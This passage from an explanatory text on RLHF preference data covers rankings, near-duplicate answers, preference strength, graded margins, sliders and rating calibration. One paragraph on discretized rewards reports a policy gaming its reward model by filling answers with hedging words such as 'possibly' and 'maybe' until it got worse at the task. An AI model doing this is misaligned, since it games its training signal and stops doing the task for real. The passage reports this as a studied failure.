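| Best and worst | 12 | 3.6 | 5 of 6 |
| Best two, in order | 12 | 3.6 | 5 of 6 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 4.6 | 6 of 6 |

A best-of-4 choice shows that the winner beat each of the other three, but not how those three compare with each other. A full ranking gives the order of all six pairs, but it carries less than six bits of information because the pairs constrain each other. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Six separate comparisons can come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking. Separate comparisons can therefore reveal a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but a ranking form can't record one.

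The bit counts are upper limits, reached when an annotator's possible responses are all equally likely, and they include noise. An annotator who picked at random from four answers would produce two bits per choice but reveal nothing about the answers' quality.

None of these responses records preference strength. The two annotators who disagreed so strongly about hedging would still give identical rankings.

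### Training on rankings

Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers into pairs. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Each answer in a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could adjust the reward model to the same answer eight times.

They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. The reward model then scored each answer only once, so nine answers took nine passes through the network instead of 36, and it predicted new judgments much better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out that without averaging, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

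This loss still treats a ranking as a collection of Bradley-Terry comparisons. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) calls the conversion rank-breaking and notes that it discards the joint structure of the ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze the conversion assuming that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, fitting the separate pairs and fitting the whole rankings both converge on the true reward as rankings accumulate. Splitting works because, under Plackett-Luce, the probability that A ranks anywhere above B is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability.

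Fitting the whole ranking gives estimates that vary less in large samples than splitting it into pairs, which treats overlapping evidence as independent. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking fit had the smaller error once there was enough data, and its advantage was larger with nine items than with four. Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the whole-ranking fit when data is limited, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

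### Near-duplicate answers

The efficiency result depends on the Plackett-Luce model being right. The model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on the list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption fails for text. Suppose a chatbot guesses a person's favourite pet, and people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats. Half of them pick "dog" when the options are "dog" and "cat". If the list also includes "feline", Plackett-Luce with equal rewards predicts that the share for "dog" falls to one third. But the dog lovers still pick "dog" and the cat lovers divide between "cat" and "feline", so the share for "dog" stays at one half.

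A learner trained on these choices makes the opposite error. "Dog" wins 50% of the time and "cat" and "feline" 25% each, so the learner assigns "dog" a reward ln 2, or 0.69, higher than the other two. The error can also reverse the order. Suppose 60% of annotators want a detailed answer and 40% want a short one, and the list has two nearly identical detailed answers and one short one. Each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the short one gets 40%, so the short answer receives the highest reward even though most annotators wanted detail.

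Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might be more robust. It doesn't help with best-of-3 choices in this example, because the short answer still beats each detailed one by 40 to 30. Full rankings do help, because people who want detail put both detailed answers first and everyone else puts them last. Splitting the rankings into pairs is less efficient than fitting Plackett-Luce to the whole rankings, but it is more accurate here. If annotators order the two near-copies at random, the pairs give the detailed answers a lead of 0.41, which correctly implies a 60% preference. Plackett-Luce gives a lead of 0.69, which has the right sign but implies 67%.

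Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotator, with instructions that made it pick an informative answer about 70% of the time. When each list held one answer of each kind, the reward model matched about 70% of new choices. When each list held one concise and three informative answers, it matched fewer than 50% and tended to score the concise answers higher, because the three informative answers had split their 70%, getting about 23% each, while the concise one got 30%. The experiment used one prompt and a simulated annotator, but the same arithmetic applies to people if they see the informative answers as interchangeable.

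A good policy makes this problem worse because it fills the lists with variations on the answer people like. Xu and colleagues prove a formula for when the order reverses, assuming there are two kinds of answer and annotators don't care which version of their preferred kind they get. If the policy produces the popular kind 80% of the time, best-of-4 choices give the other kind a higher reward whenever fewer than 66% of annotators prefer the popular kind. With best-of-9 choices, the threshold rises to 77%. With pairs it is 50%, so the majority's favourite gets the higher reward.

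Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a repair for robots that learn from the paths people choose. The method divides each option's usual weight by its total similarity to all the options, itself included:

P(a) ∝ exp(r(a)) / Σ_b s(a, b),

where s is 1 for identical options and close to 0 for unrelated ones. "Cat" and "feline" each have a total similarity of about 2 and "dog" has 1, so the shares return to a quarter, a quarter and a half.

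Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited online, who chose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the first. The standard model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the repaired model predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, closer to the repaired model's prediction, although the group had only 37 people. However, when the researchers pooled demonstrations from 12 people teaching a robot arm, the standard model gave more consistent results.

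For text, the hard part is measuring similarity. An answer about painkillers with one wrong dose differs from its corrected version by a single number, so a measure based on wording could rate them as near-duplicates, even though the annotator sees one as dangerous.

Pairwise comparisons avoid the vote-splitting in the pet example because every pair is a tie. Near-copies still shift average win rates, though, as they did with the vaccine answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that their correction, which gives less weight to similar answers, limits this effect. The proof assumes that annotators value similar answers similarly, which fits poorly when one of those answers gives the wrong dose.

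### Attention and order in longer lists

Ranking requires less reading than separate comparisons. An annotator who ranks nine answers can read each one once and produce 36 pairs, while comparing those pairs separately would take 72 readings. But ranking a long list takes a lot of concentration. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. At the same rate per answer, a list of nine would take about half an hour. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people to compare no more than seven options, which is fewer than in the longest InstructGPT lists.

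Agreement rates on longer lists can make annotators look less reliable than they are. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used four-way choices, and the researchers agreed with hired annotators 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, against 25% for random guessing. Suppose one answer is best, the other three are equally good, and everyone follows the same Plackett-Luce model. At these agreement rates, they would pick the better answer of a pair 79% and 85% of the time, which is about how reliable annotators are with ordinary pairs.

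Position also affects choices from a list. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people choosing from lists of titles favoured early positions far more than most AI models did. When an annotator picks the first acceptable answer, the resulting data is misleading because training counts every later answer as rejected, though the annotator may never have read it.

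AI annotators show smaller but measurable position effects. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had AI judges produce 15,000 rankings of five answers each. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on where it appeared in the list, compared with 20% if position had no effect. The answers were shuffled for every judgment so that position wouldn't consistently favour one of them.

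Shuffling doesn't make an individual ranking reliable, though. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave language models the same recommendation candidates in different orders and checked whether the rankings agreed. Evening out how often candidates from each input position reached the top did not necessarily make the models' preferences between pairs of candidates stable.

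### Experiments with lists and pairs

The most detailed recent comparison, Tang and Feng's *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), used a reward model as the annotator. They generated several answers to each prompt, had the reward model judge them, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on the results. They tried Plackett-Luce and a Mallows model. The Mallows model uses only the order of the answers. The chance of picking an answer falls by a constant factor with each step down the order, so the better answer of a pair wins equally often whether it is much better or only slightly better. The win rates below are against GPT-4-Turbo on a standard set of questions, with an AI judge.

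| Feedback | Choice model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Bradley-Terry | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Best 2 of 5, split into pairs | Bradley-Terry | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Best of 5 | Plackett-Luce | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Best 2 of 5 | Plackett-Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| One pair | Mallows | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Best of 5 | Mallows | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Best 2 of 5 | Mallows | 53.0% | 42.0% |
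| Best 3 of 5 | Mallows | 52.6% | 41.1% |
| Best 4 of 5 (a full ranking) | Mallows | 51.1% | 39.9% |

Splitting the top-two rankings into pairs did much worse than fitting them whole, in line with Zhu and colleagues' theory. The choice model mattered more than the format. Switching from Bradley-Terry to Mallows on single pairs added 8.5 points, while moving from pairs to top-two rankings within Mallows added 4.3. Longer rankings brought no further gain, although the differences among the last three rows are within the margin of error. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker answers is harder to judge and adds noise. Human fatigue cannot explain their results, since no people ranked the answers. Most of the advantage over ordinary pairs disappears after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it.

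Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested groupwise comparison with people in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Users sorted video clips of simulated robots into two groups and said which group was closer to the behaviour they wanted. This produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. In a separate test with simulated feedback, the trained policies earned 69% more reward. Users could also choose what to compare, so the gain doesn't come from grouping alone.

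Best-and-worst choices are a compromise between a single pick and a full ranking. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) used them on sets of four texts and scored each text by how often it was chosen as best minus how often it was chosen as worst, divided by its number of appearances. Agreement between two human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for the best text, 0.62 for the worst and 0.40 for both together. The researchers suspect that the worst was easier to identify because of the particular texts used. In RLHF, choosing the worst answer as well as the best would show which one the annotator most wants the policy to avoid, though the worst of four good answers may still be good.

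## Preference strength: how much better one answer is

Comparisons, best-of-k choices and rankings all leave out preference strength, which is how much better one answer is than another. Developers need this information because training rarely improves every answer. The same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, and the drift penalty limits how far the policy can move overall, so a change that improves the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another.

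Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observed this in an ordinary run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. The average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but for 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it started.

Counting wins ignores how much better each answer is, as an example with two models and three prompts shows. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on the other two. B wins two comparisons to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, A is better by 99.6 overall.

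Strength also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The order of the three outcomes does not settle which action is better. The paper also points out that strengths can reveal preferences between answers nobody has compared. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they must prefer B to C.

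### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from the order of answers alone. Their theorem has four premises:

- The developer has preferences over whole models. These are complete (she can rank any two models, possibly as equal) and transitive. They are continuous: if she prefers model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, some random mixture of models 1 and 3 is exactly as good to her as model 2. They are also independent: mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.
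- The data consist of prompts, pairs of answers and a record of which answer in each pair is better. There can be any number of these records.
- The algorithm has to choose from a set of feasible models, meaning those that training can reach. This can be any set.
- The algorithm succeeds only if it picks a best feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

The first premise implies that the developer values a model π at

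Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) · r(x, y),

where r includes the importance of each prompt. The preferences determine r up to a constant for each prompt and one positive multiplier shared by all prompts. The constants are the same harmless ones that comparisons leave open. However, error-free comparisons also leave open a separate multiplier for each prompt, because making every reward on one prompt 500 times larger does not change which answer is better. These multipliers determine how the developer should trade one prompt against another.

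The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer about painkillers, model 2 writes the better poem, and they are otherwise identical. One developer values the better medical answer at 100 and the better poem at 0.2, so she prefers model 1. Another has these values reversed and prefers model 2. They agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce the same dataset. An algorithm given that dataset must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model. More comparisons would not help, because the two developers would agree on those too.

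The third premise is essential. If training could reach every possible policy, knowing the order of preference would be enough, since the best policy would give the best answer to each prompt. Strength matters when improving one answer means giving up an improvement to another. The theorem concerns one person's preferences, so the problem remains even without the disagreements between annotators that cause trouble when developers pool their comparisons. It rules out a guarantee of success but doesn't estimate how often an algorithm would choose badly.

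### Whether choice frequencies reveal strength

Real annotators make mistakes, so how often they choose one answer over another reveals the reward gap between the two answers, in units of noise. If the noise is the same on every prompt, enough repeated choices would determine the trade-offs. The theorem does not cover this case, because its data contain only the ranking of the answers.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Because the frequencies are the same, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same value.

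Measuring preference strength by how often annotators choose an answer can even reverse the importance of two errors. Suppose 99% of annotators notice and penalise a spelling mistake, but only 60% spot a wrong dose and choose the correct answer. Training then gives the spelling mistake about 11 times as much weight as the wrong dose. I find this argument convincing because the frequencies depend on how easy a difference is to see, and there is no reason for that to match how much it matters.

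Whitfill and Slocum add that one judgment per pair is not enough to estimate how often one answer is preferred to the other. Even a perfect estimate of that frequency would not measure how much the preference matters.

### Willingness to pay

To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to pick the better of two answers and state the most they would pay to receive it instead of the worse one. In some cases, annotators instead valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The dataset includes both kinds of judgment.

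Five annotators made over 25,000 judgments on answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that stating a price added about 6% to 10% to the time each item took. On a small set that several of them judged, they agreed about 67% of the time, which is within the range for ordinary comparisons.

Training then fits the difference in rewards to the stated price w by minimising

Σ ( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²,

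where y′ is the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data this method always finds the best feasible model, provided that the prices equal the true differences in value. They also derive a version of DPO that uses the prices without a separate reward model.

Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge the models as a whole. Annotators compared the answers to each prompt, priced the improvements and then said which model they preferred. Across 401 cases, the cardinal method favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the cardinal method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the annotator thought the models equally good.)

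Order alone was usually enough in this setting, but prices helped when it wasn't. The test somewhat favours prices, since an annotator who has just priced three improvements may choose a model by adding up her own numbers. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied exact reward differences for the cardinal method and only their signs for DPO. The cardinal method achieved 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Human prices are much noisier, and the results of training a 7-billion-parameter model on them were more mixed:

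| Measure | DPO | Cardinal method |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Favours the preferred answer when the difference is substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favours the preferred answer when the difference is stylistic | 66.7% | 55.6% |
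| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Ordinary DPO scored 11 points higher than the cardinal method on style. That fits the theory, because the cardinal method is supposed to give up minor improvements for important ones. But the cardinal method gained only 2.4 points on substance, where both methods did worse than chance. Both also lost nearly all their Arena-Hard contests, so a rise in win rate from 3.8% to 5.9% is weak evidence of a better chatbot.

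The results depend heavily on the drift penalty. With a penalty a tenth as large, the cardinal method favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. When the penalty was 2.5 times as large, both fell to 34%.

### Stated prices and the value of money

The annotators in the study didn't actually pay. Ideally, they would sometimes have to pay for the better answer, which would give them a reason to state their true price. Whitfill and Slocum consider this impractical for language models and cite a meta-analysis to support their view that stated and actual payments are not very different.

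A general tendency to overstate prices would do little harm. If every annotator doubled every price, the doubling would disappear when the researchers divided each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. Exaggerating more for some improvements than for others would be worse, because it would change the trade-offs between them. For example, annotators might name high prices for safety because it seems the responsible thing to do.

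The method also assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many she has. This is reasonable for small sums but not for large ones. Suppose an annotator has $1,000 and the value she places on money grows with its logarithm. If she would pay $10 for one improvement, she would pay only about $634 for another that is 100 times as valuable to her. Prices therefore understate the most important differences, although they still distinguish them from minor ones much better than a count of wins does.

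Money is also worth more to some people than to others, so a rich annotator may name higher prices than a poor one who cares just as much. Dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation removes this difference, but it also removes any real difference in how much annotators care.

### Graded comparisons and margins

A more common approach is to ask whether an answer is "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". The learner then has to decide what these words mean in units of reward. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways to include the grades in the Bradley-Terry loss. If d is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other, the losses are:

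- with a margin m: −log σ(d − m)
- with a weight w: −w · log σ(d)
- with a soft label p: −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

A margin raises the gap that training aims for. With m = 3, a gap of 3 gives the same loss as a tie would without a margin. A weight makes a comparison count as if it appeared several times in the data. A soft label treats the grade as a preference rate, so the loss is lowest when the predicted rate σ(d) equals p. Afsharrad and colleagues give these examples of values that developers have used:

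| Grade | Margin (Llama 2) | Weight (HelpSteer2) | Soft label | Gap implied by the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Developers choose these numbers rather than measure them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another system, INF-ORM, which uses values of 10, 3 and 1 for "much better", "better" and "slightly better". The strongest grade is therefore worth ten slight improvements in INF-ORM and three in the other system. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses equally spaced margins by default.

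A short list of grades also limits how strong a preference raters can record. Suppose a corrected medical error gets a weight of 3 and a nicer phrase a weight of 1. The correction outweighs two nicer phrases but not four, even if it is worth 500 times as much as one phrase.

### Ordinal regression

Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the meaning of the grades from the data. Their method is ordinal regression, a standard statistical technique for ordered categories. It places thresholds along the scale of reward gaps, and each grade covers the interval between two neighbouring thresholds. The probability that an annotator's grade falls below a threshold ζ is

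σ( ζ − d ).

The probability of a particular grade is the difference between this value at the grade's lower threshold and at its upper one. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the true gap is 2. The annotator would say "significantly better" 27% of the time, "better" 35% and "slightly better" 20%. The remaining 18% of the time, she would call the answers equal or prefer the worse one. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible.

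As with unanimous comparisons, there is no finite best solution if the model fits every grade correctly, so Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large thresholds.

They trained three language models as reward models on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people graded comparisons on a seven-level scale. They then tested the reward models on two benchmarks that check whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. A version with symmetric thresholds, in which "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" cover equally wide intervals, had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. One of the hand-set methods did best in most of the others.

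The ordinal model improves more clearly at predicting preference strength. On 448 test comparisons, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Fitting thresholds to an already trained reward model achieved at best 16% and 49%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the ordinal model with a standard Bradley-Terry model on one benchmark. The ordinal model made 35% fewer errors, and when it gave the wrong answer a higher reward, the average gap between the two answers' rewards was 87% smaller. The smaller gap is harder to interpret than the drop in errors, because the two models' rewards may be on different scales and the penalty on thresholds may keep the ordinal model's rewards small.

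Even with learned thresholds, grades have the same problem as choice frequencies. An annotator may write "significantly better" because a difference matters a great deal or because it is obvious. Both reasons produce the same label, so the instructions have to make clear which one the grade should express.

### Sliders

A slider lets people express strength without choosing among a few words. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot motions, P and Q, and asked them to move a slider between −1 (strongly prefer Q) and 1 (strongly prefer P). They assume that without noise the slider's position is

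ψ = ( r(P) − r(Q) ) / (α · δ),

with values beyond −1 or 1 cut off at the ends. Here δ is the largest reward gap between any two possible motions, and α is the fraction of that gap at which the person already moves the slider all the way.

If the slider is at 0.5 for one pair and 0.25 for another, the first reward gap is twice the second. An ordinary choice would only show that both gaps are positive. Sliders therefore measure the relative strength of each person's preferences, as long as she doesn't reach the end of the scale. At the end, the setting shows only that the gap is at least α · δ.

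In a driving simulation, Wilde and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward matched the simulated user's true reward, where 1 is a perfect match. After 20 questions chosen to be as informative as possible, the reward learned from sliders scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a three-way choice between P, Q and "about equal".

They then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot arm served a drink. Participants cared about things such as the type of drink, the speed and whether the arm passed over a pan. They answered ten questions in each format. Rewards learned from the slider predicted their later slider answers significantly better, but people did not rate the resulting robot motions significantly higher. Participants also found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive.

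Perhaps the final motions did not improve because the task was too easy. In the driving simulation, the best motion according to the three-way choices already achieved 97% of the possible reward. Sliders are more likely to help when the learner must make fine trade-offs.

### Comparing one preference with another

It is also possible to measure strength using only comparisons. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator who prefers A to B on one prompt and C to D on another says which improvement is larger. If she picks the first, then

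r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

A single judgment of which preference is stronger would settle the two-prompt case in the impossibility theorem. One judgment is not enough when one large improvement competes with several small ones. However, ResponseRank cites a classic result that enough comparisons of differences can determine utilities up to a shared multiplier and a constant. In training, Chittepu and colleagues use the current gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one.

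They tested this on a dataset with AI-generated scores, using the scores to decide which preference in each pair was stronger and then discarding the scores. With a larger reward model as judge, the resulting policy beat ordinary DPO on 62.4% of prompts. Policies trained with the exact score differences as margins won 61.3%, and those with a fixed margin of 1 won 54.9%. When GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly, the new method won 62.2% and the score-based margins 56.9%. The method needs only simple judgments, but no people made them in these experiments, so it is still unclear how reliably people could decide whether a preference for a better poem is stronger than a preference for a safer medical answer.

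One variant gave weak preferences as large a share of the data as strong ones. Its accuracy on test pairs rose from about 71% to 80%, but its win rate was only 57.8%. It had learned more of the weak preferences at the expense of the strong ones. Accuracy counts each pair equally, so it can rise while the answers people care about most get worse.

Some researchers look for signs of strength in data they already have. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines decision times with choices on this basis. In the ResponseRank experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues used such signals only to rank comparisons by strength, so they did not have to assume how many seconds correspond to a given reward gap. On a dataset with four judgments per comparison, they tried three signals:

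- Agreement among the four annotators improved the reward model's score on a benchmark by 3.0 points.
- Stated strength, recorded as "slight" or "clear", improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response time did not help, perhaps because annotators were also filling in other questions.

Agreement measures how often people choose the same answer, so it too reflects how visible a difference is. The benchmark tests whether the reward model orders answers correctly, and a signal that identifies the clearest cases can help with that without measuring how much the differences matter. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that agreement measures importance better than asking people does.

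### Training on ranks or coarse levels

Other researchers have concluded the opposite, that if the sizes of learned rewards are unreliable, perhaps training should ignore them. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this by modifying GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. GOPO instead assigns evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst.

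For example, of the two annotators who disagreed about hedging, the first valued A, C and B at 10, 9 and 0, and the second valued them at 10, 1 and 0.

| Answer | GRPO, first annotator | GRPO, second annotator | GOPO, either annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 1.41 | 2 |
| C | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0 |
| B | −1.41 | −0.82 | −2 |

GRPO encourages the hedged answer C for the first annotator and discourages it for the second. GOPO treats both annotators alike.

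However, GRPO already discards differences in preference strength between prompts. Multiplying every reward on a prompt by 500 also multiplies their standard deviation by 500, and GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. A developer who carefully collected data on how important different prompts are would lose much of that data's value by training with GRPO in this form.

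Choi and colleagues compared the two algorithms on summarisation, chat and instruction following, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 judged GOPO's answers better in most comparisons, usually by a small margin. With the largest model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps.

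Some of this speed may come from larger updates rather than from ranks. GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's, and with eight answers per prompt, the random part of each update has an average squared size about 1.7 times GRPO's, by Choi and colleagues' formula. They acknowledge that GOPO's policy also drifts from its starting point faster. A comparison with equally large updates would show how much the ranks contribute.

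Ranks also exaggerate tiny differences by turning them into full steps. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that many answers are equally good and should get the same reward. In their example, the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, though both answers are correct. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

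One solution is to group answers with similar rewards. The program scores each answer several times while randomly switching off a small part of the reward model, which shows how uncertain the score is. It then groups answers whose true scores are probably close and gives the groups whole-number rewards in order. This makes training about 15% slower.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether grouping prevents the policy from exploiting irrelevant preferences. They trained a reward model on pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions correctly, and in the other 20%, it used more words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the raw rewards eventually filled its answers with these words and became worse at the task. Grouping greatly reduced the problem.

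They also trained policies with four existing reward models on three tasks and two drift penalties. Grouped rewards did better in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no significant difference. With only three runs per setting, the test could easily miss harm. In one case, a single failed run lowered the average mathematics score from 51.6 to 33.4, but the runs varied too much for the drop to be significant. All the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter starting model.

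These results suggest that developers should not trust small reward gaps merely because a reward model produces them. They do not show that direct measurements of strength are useless, because neither GOPO nor grouping was tested on rewards learned from prices or sliders. Grouping handles small gaps well, but it also discards the size of large ones. If A, C and B fall into three groups, they get evenly spaced rewards, so the answer with the wrong dose ranks below the hedged answer by only as much as the hedged answer ranks below the curt one.

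## Scalar ratings and their calibration

A scalar rating gives a number to a single answer on its own, such as 5 out of 7 or 80 out of 100, whereas comparisons, rankings and stated prices describe one answer relative to another.

Two datasets supply much of the evidence about ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't tie later scores to earlier ones. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

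The usual way to learn from ratings is regression. If an annotator gives answer y to prompt x the rating s, training minimises

Σ ( r(x, y) − s )²,

where the sum runs over all the ratings. With unlimited ratings of an answer, the loss is lowest when the answer's reward equals its average rating.

### What ratings add

Ratings can fix the overall level of the reward, which comparisons leave open. If a reward model is fitted to ratings by regression, adding 100 to every reward would greatly increase the loss. Ratings can also record that two robot motions are both poor. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that someone comparing two such motions can call them equal but cannot say that both are poor.

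Ratings also let us compare answers to different prompts. If an answer about taxes gets a 6 and an answer about painkillers gets a 3, the tax answer is better on that scale, though nobody compared the two directly. If each step on the scale is worth the same everywhere, we can use ratings to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another, which we can't do with a ranking alone.

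Averaging ratings preserves large differences in value that comparisons don't record. In two earlier examples, training on comparisons ranked an answer whose merit most annotators overlooked below a mediocre one, and the plain explanation of vaccines below the mixed one. If annotators reported their values as ratings, regression would reverse both rankings, because each answer's reward would equal its average value. However, an annotator can gain influence by exaggerating their ratings.

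Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because ratings express intensity and researchers can convert them into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that rating is harder than comparing, which makes each person's answers noisier, and that ratings are less comparable between people.

All these advantages depend on calibration, meaning the same number stands for the same quality across annotators, occasions and prompts. Calibration fails when annotators use different parts of the scale, when one annotator's standards drift, or when the steps of the scale are unequal.

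### Annotators who use different parts of the scale

Suppose a lenient annotator uses only 6 and 7, and a strict one uses 2 to 5. The lenient annotator gives a 6, her lowest rating, to an answer that states the wrong dose of a painkiller. The strict annotator gives a 5, her highest, to a clear, correct answer to another question. Regression treats both numbers as measurements on the same scale, so it trains the reward model to score the dangerous answer above the correct one.

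If developers assign answers to many annotators at random, differences in how strictly people rate add noise but average out. They cause errors that don't average out when particular annotators handle particular material. This can easily happen in PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts, so a strict person's ratings apply only to the topics she chose. PluriHarms avoids the problem because all 100 people rated the same requests.

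Differences in how widely annotators spread their ratings cause problems even when everyone rates every answer. Suppose the lenient annotator gives answer P a 7 and answer Q a 6, while the strict one gives P a 2 and Q a 5. Each prefers a different answer, but Q has the higher average, 5.5 to 4.5, because the strict annotator's ratings are three points apart and the lenient annotator's are only one point apart. The strict annotator may have a stronger preference, or she may just use more of the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) note in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that showing everyone the same scale does not make them use it in the same way.

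### Unequal steps and the Likert reversal

Many rating forms use a Likert scale, a short list of ordered levels such as 1 to 5. The steps between levels may not be equally large. An annotator might use 1 for a harmful answer, 2 for a useless one, 4 for a good one and 5 for a slightly better one. Moving four answers from 1 to 2 would then do far more good than moving five answers from 4 to 5, but the second change would raise the average rating more. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers on text generation treated the steps as equal, and only one justified it.

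Averages can mislead even when the steps are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suppose that an annotator has an exact value u for each answer, between 0 and 5, and rounds it up to get a rating. Rounding adds ⌈u⌉ − u, which is less than one step. If it adds more to one policy's answers than to another's, the average ratings can reverse the annotator's preference:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
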